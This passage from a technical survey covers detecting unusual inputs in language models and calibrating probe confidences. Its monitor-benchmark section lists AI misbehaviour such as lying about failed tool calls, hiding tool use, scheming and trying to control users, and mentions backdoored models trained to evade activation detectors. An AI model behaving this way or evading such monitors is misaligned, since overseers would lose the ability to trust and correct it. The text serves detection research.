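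Reversing the score's sign would correct the ranking for hate speech but make it wrong for spam, and we can't tell which case applies without labelled anomalies. Rescaling each input's feature vector to the same length raised the AUROC for toxic comments from 0.467 to 0.521, but this could still be due to chance.

### Anomalous reasoning in "quirky" models

An input can look ordinary and still make a model reason unusually. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, tries to flag such cases by comparing the model's internal processing of an input with its processing of trusted inputs. The detector only has to find a difference, not identify what is wrong.

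*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested distance-based anomaly detection on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The researchers trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answer, combined the probes' outputs into one vector per prompt, and measured each vector's Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. They used this distance to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The average AUROC was 0.95, according to *mad research update*, a report from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI.

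A detector could get such a score simply by flagging any prompt without the name "Alice", which appeared in all the reference prompts. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names paired with correct answers and 16 paired with the faulty rule. The reference set contained easy questions with four of the first 16 names, and the test set contained hard questions with 12 other names from each group. In a comparison using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, this change improved detection only on modular addition. Detection on the other tasks did not improve, and it often got much worse.

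The researchers compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some used activations directly, and others used attributions, which estimate how much the balance between "Yes" and "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. The table gives the AUROC averaged over tasks, with a dash for unreported results.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
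| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of SAE latents never active on the reference | – | 0.737 |
| Probe trained to recognize common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Change in the answer when the question is reworded | 0.506 | – |

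These averages combine near-perfect results with failures. On the five arithmetic tasks, the average over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five, Llama's averages were between 0.42 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Three of these failures are unsurprising because the fine-tuned Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions. But it had learned to do so for questions about city populations and text sentiment, and the detectors still failed. Mistral's results on the non-arithmetic tasks ranged from 0.49 for sentiment to 0.91 for populations.

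Switching to another detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from the SAE count, so all three appear to rely on the same differences. The distance between the two groups' average activations, relative to the overall variation, mattered more than the choice of detector. Attributions were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and were sometimes slightly better than guessing where activations failed. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

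The detectors seem to have responded more to the situation in which the faulty rule applied than to wrong answers. The faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck, and on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where both rules gave the same answer and 0.790 where they differed. This is reasonable for a method meant to detect unusual processing, but the detector could also have detected something that the 16 "faulty" names have in common, since the model had to learn to group them.

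Detectors that also had access to the unlabelled test questions did somewhat better, with the best reaching 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could use these detectors to review past traffic, but not to stop the first anomaly. In *mad research update 2*, EleutherAI acknowledges that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

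*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method that slightly changes the model's parameters and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. The method does not measure activations. The paper reports near-perfect detection of backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior) in language models, including models trained to evade detectors that read activations. A backdoor is a sharper change than a faulty rule for judging sentiment, so this result does not show that the method would succeed where the activation detectors failed on Llama.

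### Adding distance to a safety classifier

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the most practical test so far. Its benchmark, MOOD, seems to be a later version of the same four researchers' MAAD. It tests whether a monitor can catch kinds of misbehavior that were missing from its training data. Commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on most known kinds, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds they had left out. In one example, every function call in the training data succeeds, while in the test a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked.

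The monitor adds two scores:

combined score = classifier score + λ × OOD score

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned it on the new kinds of unsafe conversation. One OOD score was the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's final-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. Another was the average perplexity per token of a model fine-tuned on those conversations. The table shows how many unsafe conversations each monitor detected when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. All results are for Gemma 2 9B.

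| Kind of misbehavior | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
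| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

Using both OOD scores together raised the average to 45.7%. An ensemble of five classifiers did no better than one, because their scores were highly correlated. The gain from OOD detection is modest, but it takes less compute than using a larger model. With Qwen2.5, the best combination on the 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat the classifier alone on the 32-billion-parameter model.

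The detectors helped least where the classifier detected almost nothing. Perplexity probably failed on tool use because a lie about a function call may involve only a few unusual tokens in a long conversation. Hofmann and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure of plain averages. The Mahalanobis distance is also limited because it uses activations from a model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations, and such a model may discard differences that did not matter for this task. Even so, these activations worked better than those of the original pretrained model.

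The benchmark also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, and adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4%, although its threshold allowed only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. The false-alarm rate on familiar conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rate on new kinds of harmless input.

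When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference, the rate fell to 7.6%, while the share of misbehavior caught stayed at 44.8%. An operator who noticed such errors could correct them quickly. But the added conversations would probably make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar too. The experiment could not test this because all the benchmark's Swahili conversations are harmless.

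### Do activations grow sparser as inputs become less familiar?

Another possible sign of unfamiliarity needs no reference set to compute. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the final-layer activation at the last token of the prompt is concentrated in a few of its numbers. Their main measure is

top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of the numbers) / (sum of squares of all the numbers)

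For ten numbers of equal size, the top-10% energy is 0.1. If one number is 3 and the other nine are 1, the top-10% energy is 9/18, or 0.5. They also used effective rank, which estimates how many numbers contribute substantially, and Hoyer sparsity, which compares the sum of the absolute values with the length of the vector.

In Qwen2.5 models, activations became sparser on all these measures as mathematics problems became harder and as the number of options in multiple-choice questions rose from 10 to 15 to 20. Lengthening the context from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens also made activations sparser, but mainly in the last layers. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge produced sparser activations than truthful ones, with a top-5% energy about 0.06 higher.

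Despite the paper's title, its September 2026 version describes the finding mainly as an effect of difficulty. Input length could also explain it, since extra answer options and longer contexts add tokens, and hard mathematics problems may take more words to state. Sparsity could also reflect uncertainty about the next token, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from this activation. More answer options and contradictory passages could both spread the probability over more answers.

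To study familiarity more directly, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts. They tested facts from the training data, new facts that follow from familiar combinations of rules, and new facts that require unfamiliar combinations. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, the top-5% energy after 2,500 training steps was 29.60%, 29.75% and 30.11%, respectively. This order fits the claim, but accuracy also fell across the three sets, from 81% to 63% to 38%, so this experiment does not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty either. The differences are also much smaller than the changes during training, when the same measure rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% and then fell to 27.8%. Smaller models showed no consistent trend.

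Jin and colleagues say that the effect is noisy for single inputs, and the p-values can make it look stronger than it is. On 10,000 mathematics problems, the correlations with difficulty had p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with so many problems, a correlation of about 0.22 would produce a p-value that low while explaining only about 5% of the variation.

For each problem, the researchers used sparsity to choose worked examples of similar difficulty to include in the prompt. The model answered 76.6% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 correctly with this method, compared with 75.2% with an existing selection method. The difference is seven problems, which could easily be due to chance.

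To tell whether sparser activations reflect unfamiliarity or difficulty, researchers would need to compare unfamiliar but easy inputs, such as single-digit sums in an invented notation that the prompt explains, with familiar but hard inputs of the same length. If only the hard inputs produce sparser activations, sparsity measures difficulty. Either way, sparsity is a poor signal for detecting conflicts, because a long prompt or a hard problem can increase it, just as a contradiction can.

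## How is an internal signal turned into a calibrated confidence?

A projection onto a direction can be any number, and making the direction vector ten times longer multiplies every projection by ten without changing the order of the inputs. A projection is therefore not a probability, and neither is a Mahalanobis distance or a measure of sparsity. To turn such a score into a probability, researchers need labelled examples that show how often inputs with that score have the property being detected.

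A logistic regression probe outputs numbers between 0 and 1, but they can be badly wrong as probabilities. When the training set is small enough for the probe to fit every label, its outputs move towards 0 or 1, even if it makes many mistakes on new inputs.

### Labels and a probe

Most calibration research concerns the chance that an answer is right. A conflict probe would be calibrated the same way, but with different labels. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had Gemma 2 2B answer about 88,000 questions, nearly all from SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. A program marked an answer as right if it contained a reference answer or overlapped closely with one. They then trained a linear probe to predict these marks from the final-layer activation at the last token of the answer. On 10,705 new questions, 81% of which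 the model answered correctly, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.88.

But its confidence was much too low. One reason is that the researchers gave right answers less weight in training because they were so common. If the weights made right and wrong answers count equally in total, an output of 0.5 would mean about an 81% chance of a right answer. The new questions also had several reference answers each, instead of the one used in training, so the program accepted more answers as right.

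### Two measures of calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a probe gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right. It gives 40 answers a confidence of 0.4, and 16 are right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so

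ECE = 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.06

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the example, the 60 answers contribute 48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² = 10.2 and the other 40 contribute 16 × 0.6² + 24 × 0.4² = 9.6, so the average is 19.8/100 = 0.198. Lower is better for both measures.

The probe in the example is overconfident in the first group. Lowering its confidence there from 0.9 to 0.8 fixes this, but so does giving every answer a confidence of 0.64, the overall accuracy.

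| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.71 |
| 0.64 and 0.64 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |

The AUROC stays at 0.71 when 0.9 becomes 0.8 because the first group still scores higher than the second. The constant confidence has a perfect ECE, but the Brier score penalizes it, because this score splits into three parts:

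Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here p is the overall accuracy. The calibration error is like ECE but with squared gaps, and resolution measures how far accuracy in each group differs from p. For the original probe, the calibration error is 0.006, the resolution is 0.0384 and the remaining term is 0.2304. Rescaling removes the calibration error but can't increase the resolution.

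### Three ways to rescale

Researchers fit the rescaling on held-out examples, because a probe looks more accurate on its training data than it is on new data. They then need a third set of examples to test the rescaled confidence.

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, fits a logistic regression with only two parameters, a and b, to the probe's raw score s:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

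In the example, the raw scores are the log odds of 0.9 and 0.4, which are 2.20 and −0.41. With a = 0.69 and b = −0.13, the formula returns 0.8 and 0.4. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes a refinement for small samples that replaces the labels 1 and 0 with targets slightly below 1 and slightly above 0. With 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, the targets would be 65/66 for the right answers and 1/38 for the wrong ones.

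Temperature scaling divides the score by a single number T, so it can make all confidences more or less extreme but can't shift them up or down. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) chooses the T that makes the labels of held-out examples most probable. In the example, T is about 1.55, which turns 0.9 into 0.80 but also moves 0.4 to 0.44, so an ECE of about 0.017 remains.

Isotonic regression assumes only that confidence should never fall as the score rises. It fits a step function, merging two groups when the higher-scoring one is less accurate. Because it assumes so little, the method is flexible, which helps with large samples but causes overfitting in small ones.

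Applying a strictly increasing function to the score leaves the AUROC unchanged. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its slope a is positive, as it was in all 22 fits in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Isotonic regression can alter the AUROC slightly because it merges some distinct scores into ties. Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first, but when a model divides its probability among three or more options, it can change which of two questions looks more certain.

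Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Alves and Vermeersch's probe from 0.22 to 0.006, while its AUROC stayed at 0.88. The probe's Brier score fell from 0.16, which was no better than that of a constant confidence, to 0.09. The table compares the probe with other ways to get a confidence. The last column gives the share of answers that an operator could accept without review if 95% of the accepted answers had to be right.

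| Source of the confidence | AUROC | ECE before rescaling | Brier score after rescaling | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Classifier on the text (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| The model, asked to judge its answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| A number the model writes with its answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.0% |

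The two scores that were worst for choosing which answers to accept had the lowest ECE before rescaling. Their values cluster near the overall accuracy, like the constant in the worked example. After rescaling, every method had an ECE of at most 0.020, so the remaining differences between methods came almost entirely from how well their scores separate right from wrong answers.

Rescaling works less well with little data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four models to judge proposed answers to medical exam questions, written in four styles from textbook prose to internet slang. They fitted each rescaling method on only about 100 examples. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341 for raw outputs, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt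 scaling. They attribute the poor result for isotonic regression to overfitting.

The test set also had only about 100 examples, which makes the remaining error hard to interpret. With ten examples in each of ten bins, accuracy in a bin varies so much by chance that even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of around 0.1, so some of the remaining 0.135 is probably noise. The gap between raw and Platt-scaled outputs is too large for noise to explain.

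### Why the threshold depends on the base rate

As the earlier threshold example showed, most of a good detector's alarms can be false when conflicts are rare. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of conflicts (its recall) and raises false alarms on 5% of inputs without one. If 1% of inputs contain a conflict (the base rate), about 16% of its alarms are real, but if half of inputs do, 95% are real.

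Calibrated probabilities have the same problem. Most conflict datasets are balanced, so a detector calibrated on one gives probabilities that assume a base rate of 50%. If the conflicts and the other inputs each look as they did in the dataset, and only their proportions change, an operator can correct for this by multiplying odds:

odds in use = odds from the detector × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in calibration)

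In a balanced dataset, where the base-rate odds of a conflict are 1, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. When 1% of inputs contain a conflict, the base-rate odds are 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9/99, a probability of about 8%. The detector would have to output 0.99 before a conflict was as likely as not. In Platt scaling, this correction lowers the intercept b by 4.6.

The probe for right answers shows how much such a change can matter. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers it accepted were right. When Alves and Vermeersch applied it to six other question-answering datasets, where the model got 65% of questions right instead of 81%, that figure fell to 88%. They say their data do not separate the effect of the lower accuracy from that of changes in the scores. But if the probe had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, the lower accuracy alone would have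 reduced the figure to about 89%. The scores also changed, since the probe accepted 63% of the right answers, down from 76%.

The best threshold can also change with writing style alone. For one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, even though every style had the same proportion of right answers.

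### Conformal thresholds

A threshold that meets an accuracy target on one sample may miss it on the next. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for 97% accuracy on a linear classifier that reads only text, but 94.2% of the answers it accepted on held-out questions were right. Conformal prediction can be used to choose thresholds with a guarantee that holds even for small samples.

Suppose an operator wants at most 5% false alarms and has conflict scores for 99 conflict-free inputs. The conformal threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores, and the detector flags anything above it. If the next conflict-free input comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds even if the scores aren't probabilities and don't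 follow a bell curve. It also holds for a useless detector, which would catch only about 5% of conflicts.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. New kinds of documents and attackers who adapt to the detector generally break it, and an operator would most want a guarantee in these cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes a threshold on held-out data but claims no conformal guarantee, citing changes in the inputs as one reason. A threshold set on conflict-free inputs remains valid when conflicts become more or less common, as long as the distribution of conflict-free inputs doesn't change.

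Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use this method to decide when a model should answer "I don't know". They compute an uncertainty score for each of n calibration questions. To answer a share 1 − α of new questions, they set

threshold = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The model answers only if its uncertainty is no higher than this. A second bound concerns accuracy:

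accuracy when answering ≥ (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))

For example, suppose a model would be right on 60% of questions, and the threshold lets it answer half of all questions while keeping 75% of its right answers. With 999 calibration questions, the bound is 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.501, or about 90%. The second bound is less reliable than it looks, because the formula treats the accuracy measured on the calibration questions as the true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, the measured accuracy could easily be off by five percentage points. In the paper's test on simple factual questions, both bounds held across a wide range of thresholds.

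A trained calibrator computes the score from token probabilities and features of the activations: how much the feed-forward networks add to the residual stream, how far they rotate it, and how close the activations are to the averages for right and wrong answers. For Gemma 3 4B, the score's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86 on six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. This comparison favors the trained score because perplexity needs no labels. The conformal guarantee on the share of questions answered would hold for either score, but the answers given are more accurate when the score better separates right answers from wrong ones.

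### What has followed since 2022

This research largely goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer. The prediction rose appropriately when the prompt contained relevant source material. It partly carried over to new tasks but was poorly calibrated there. Later researchers have tried to use more of the model's computation, get the confidence earlier, and avoid the need for difficult training questions.

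Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, use the path of the activations through the layers. They record what each layer's feed-forward network adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and describe the sum of these steps with eleven features per layer. One of them is

coherence = length of the sum so far / total length of the steps so far

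Two steps of (1, 0) give a coherence of 1. A step of (1, 0) followed by (−0.5, 0) gives 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, because the second step partly reverses the first. A sparse logistic regression combines the features with the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

The researchers tested nine models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five multiple-choice datasets. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among the k most confident answers, averaged over every possible k. With three right answers and one wrong one, the AURC is 0.06 if the wrong answer has the lowest confidence and 0.52 if it has the highest. The path-based score beat the model's own answer probability in 41 of 45 model-dataset pairs. The largest improvement was for Llama 3.2 3B on the MMLU knowledge test, where the AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287.

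AURC measures ranking, not calibration, despite the paper's title. The training also gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, so an operator would still have to rescale the outputs. A probe that used the full activations from all layers sometimes did much better than one that used the path features. For Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset about errors in summaries, the AURC (lower is better) was 0.422 for the answer probability, 0.211 for the path features and 0.130 for the full activations. The path features are easier to interpret, but they can discard much of the information in the activations.

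A model's activations generally predict correctness better after it has written an answer, but by then it has already done the computation. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tries to predict this post-answer confidence before the model answers. The method trains a probe on activations recorded after the answer, then trains a second predictor to reproduce that probe's output from activations recorded before the answer. The table gives averages over five open models. The ECE figures come from a smaller run than the AUROC figures.

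| Questions | AUROC: before, distilled, after | ECE: before, distilled, after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696, 0.731, 0.756 | 0.156, 0.121, 0.104 |
| Logic | 0.628, 0.696, 0.722 | 0.231, 0.183, 0.153 |
| Mathematics | 0.634, 0.652, 0.668 | 0.275, 0.250, 0.224 |

On these averages, the distilled predictor closes 53% to 72% of the gap in AUROC. Kale reports 32% to 66%, perhaps from averaging over models in a different way. The gain in AUROC is more interesting than the gain in ECE, which Platt scaling might have achieved. Kale describes no such step, and even the best ECE values are far above the 0.006 in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment. The paper also reports that the distilled predictor beats an ordinary probe when both are trained on 25 examples, but the predictor's targets came from a probe trained on the full training set. All the activations come from prompts that ask the model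 for its confidence, so a monitor may not find the same signal on ordinary prompts.

Both methods need questions that the model gets wrong, and these are becoming harder to find. If a model answers nearly every training question correctly, a probe can learn to predict "right" every time. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) therefore damage a copy of the model, train a probe on the copy's activations and mistakes, and apply the probe to the original. They damage the copy either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers, or with unlearning, which trains the copy to do worse on easy science questions.

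The probes were trained on 1,000 easy questions and tested on two difficult benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Each benchmark was tested with three models and with activations from before or after the answer, for a total of twelve comparisons. Dropout improved the Brier score in eleven of them. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, with activations from after the answer, it reduced the ECE from 0.551 to 0.179. But the AUROC fell in half of the twelve comparisons, including this one, where it went from 0.685 to 0.624.

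Much of the improvement may come from lowering confidence overall. On an easy benchmark, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six cases. In ten of the twelve difficult comparisons, giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's actual accuracy would have produced a better Brier score than any of the probes. The method can still be useful because that accuracy isn't known in advance, but it mostly corrects the average confidence and does little to identify which answers are wrong.

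The dropout method seems to work even without natural mistakes in the training data. When Hager and colleagues removed every training question that Llama had answered wrongly, the ordinary probe's ECE on GPQA worsened from 0.582 to 0.747, while the dropout probe's improved slightly, to 0.390. They also tried using ambiguous questions to supply the missing uncertainty. The resulting probe had an AUROC of only 0.435 for Llama's answers on GPQA, compared with 0.685 for the ordinary probe, so learning to recognize ambiguity did not teach it to recognize wrong answers.

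## Do well-calibrated models flag unfamiliar inputs internally?

A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, without having an internal signal that an input is unfamiliar. It can also have that signal and be poorly calibrated. Calibration may seem to require the signal because models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

### Four ways to be confident

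Suppose a model answers 900 familiar questions with 80% accuracy and 100 unfamiliar ones with 20% accuracy. It gets 720 + 20 = 740 of the 1,000 right, or 74%. The table shows four ways it could state its confidence. The last column gives the AUROC for using lower confidence to identify unfamiliar questions.

| Confidence on familiar questions | Confidence on unfamiliar questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
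| 74% | 74% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.175 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.21 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the model is perfectly calibrated on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions but does not flag the unfamiliar ones. In the second row, it separates the two groups perfectly, but its confidence is 15 points too high on familiar questions and 40 points too high on unfamiliar ones.

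Calibration is even less informative about activations, which could separate the two groups in all four rows. Platt scaling can correct a model's calibration without changing its activations, so a low ECE is no evidence of what the activations contain.

The intuition that well-calibrated models flag unfamiliar inputs internally holds under a stricter standard, which requires confidence to match accuracy within each group. If a model is right on 80% of familiar questions and 20% of unfamiliar ones, its average confidence in each group must match those rates. A model that computes this confidence itself must have activations that differ between the groups. But this argument applies only where accuracy differs, and a model can do equally well on an unfamiliar input, such as a request for a sonnet at a help desk.

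Models often fail the stricter standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, define a local error for each input:

local error = chance that the answer is right − stated confidence

For the model that always says 74%, accuracy minus confidence is +0.06 on the 900 familiar questions and −0.54 on the 100 unfamiliar ones. These errors cancel because 900 × 0.06 = 100 × 0.54. The researchers trained a small network to place inputs with similar errors close together, then averaged the errors among neighbors. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, they often found regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that an overall measure would hide, although some models were off by about the same amount everywhere. They did not test whether the overconfident regions contain unfamiliar inputs.

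### Comparisons between models

Calibration and internal flagging of unfamiliar inputs could still be correlated in practice. To find out, researchers would have to measure both in many models, or in several versions of one model, and no study seems to have done this directly. The work on latents for unfamiliar names and on sparser activations looked for internal signals but did not relate them to calibration.

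Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, come closest in design to testing this question. They tested 15 models, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. Using 421 general-knowledge questions, they measured calibration and trained a linear regression on each layer's activations to predict the level of disagreement among older adults about the answers. In Gemma 2 9B, the predictions correlated with human disagreement at about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for scores based on output probabilities. Instruction tuning worsened many of the calibration measures on multiple-choice questions. But people can disagree about a fact that the model has seen thousands of times, so the regressions don't measure what is unfamiliar to the model.

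*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some kinds of reasoning training damaged both calibration and a probe's ability to predict which answers were right. The probe result isn't usable as evidence that the two decline together, because the paper's table probably contains the wrong numbers. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own scores on TriviaQA. One probe is listed at 15.5% on a yes-or-no task, where reversing its answers would give 84.5%.

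There is better evidence from one model before and after calibration training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model that wrote a confidence p after its answer with 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, then

expected reward = q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by giving its true chance of being right. Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The pattern of similarities between activations also barely changed. The researchers conclude that the model already had a confidence signal and learned to express it better. This is plausible, but a comparison of whole activations could miss a change along a single direction. The researchers did not compare familiar with unfamiliar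 inputs in this analysis.

Better calibration doesn't always come with better error detection. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improved calibration on two question sets unlike its training data, but other methods with higher calibration error were sometimes slightly better at predicting failures.

### Internal confidence and stated confidence

A badly calibrated model can have activations that predict its accuracy well. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted the share of correct answers from activations on a prompt that asked only for a solution. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a confidence rating. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and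 the second up to 85%, but the cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

The researchers conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. The cosine alone is weak evidence for this. If two numbers in an activation are correlated at 0.9 and each probe reads a different one, the probes' directions have a cosine of 0, but their outputs are still correlated at 0.9. The cosine also depended on the prompt. When calculated from differences in means instead of probes, it reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

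In a second, more convincing experiment, Miao and Ungar used the first probe's estimate to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would be close to that estimate. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B. The activations therefore contained information about accuracy that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. An operator could also skip the steering and use the probe's estimate directly.

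Other evidence suggests that the output already reveals most of this information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the probes' apparent advantage to badly calibrated outputs. Correcting the outputs reduced the probes' lead in AUROC to between 0.008 and 0.076. However, both papers concern right and wrong answers, not familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Entropy and surprise

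Surprise is closer to unfamiliarity than entropy is. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. Entropy is the average surprise of the next token under the model's own probabilities. Unfamiliar text usually contains more surprising tokens, so an internal record of surprise could serve as a familiarity signal.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for records of surprise and entropy in the activations of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They sorted the activations into bins by measured surprise or entropy and averaged each bin. The averages formed ordered curves, so an observer can read both quantities from the activations.

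When the base and tuned models read the same web text, these curves ran in similar directions for seven of the eight quantities tested, with cosines from 0.33 to 0.74. When the tuned model read its own responses, all eight cosines between its curves and the base model's web-text curves were negative. The tuned model's curves also changed direction when its responses were replaced with another model's in the same chat format, which suggests that who wrote the text matters more than the format.

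Steering towards higher surprise made the model's next prediction less certain, and steering towards lower surprise made it more certain. Steering along the entropy curve over a range of 0.93 nats (a unit of entropy) changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats on chats and 0.06 on web text. The two experiments used different layers and strengths, but the model seems to use its record of surprise and not its record of entropy.

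Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also seems to teach models to distinguish their own text from other text. In OLMo 3 32B, the base model was no more certain when reading its own responses than when reading other models'. A gap appeared after the first stage of post-training and had widened by the last. This ability may improve while calibration gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that post-training harms calibration, but *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that it improved calibration in Qwen3 models of various sizes, so the relationship may differ between model families. "Unfamiliar" here means unlike the model's own writing, which includes most ordinary prose.

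### A typo detector with excellent calibration

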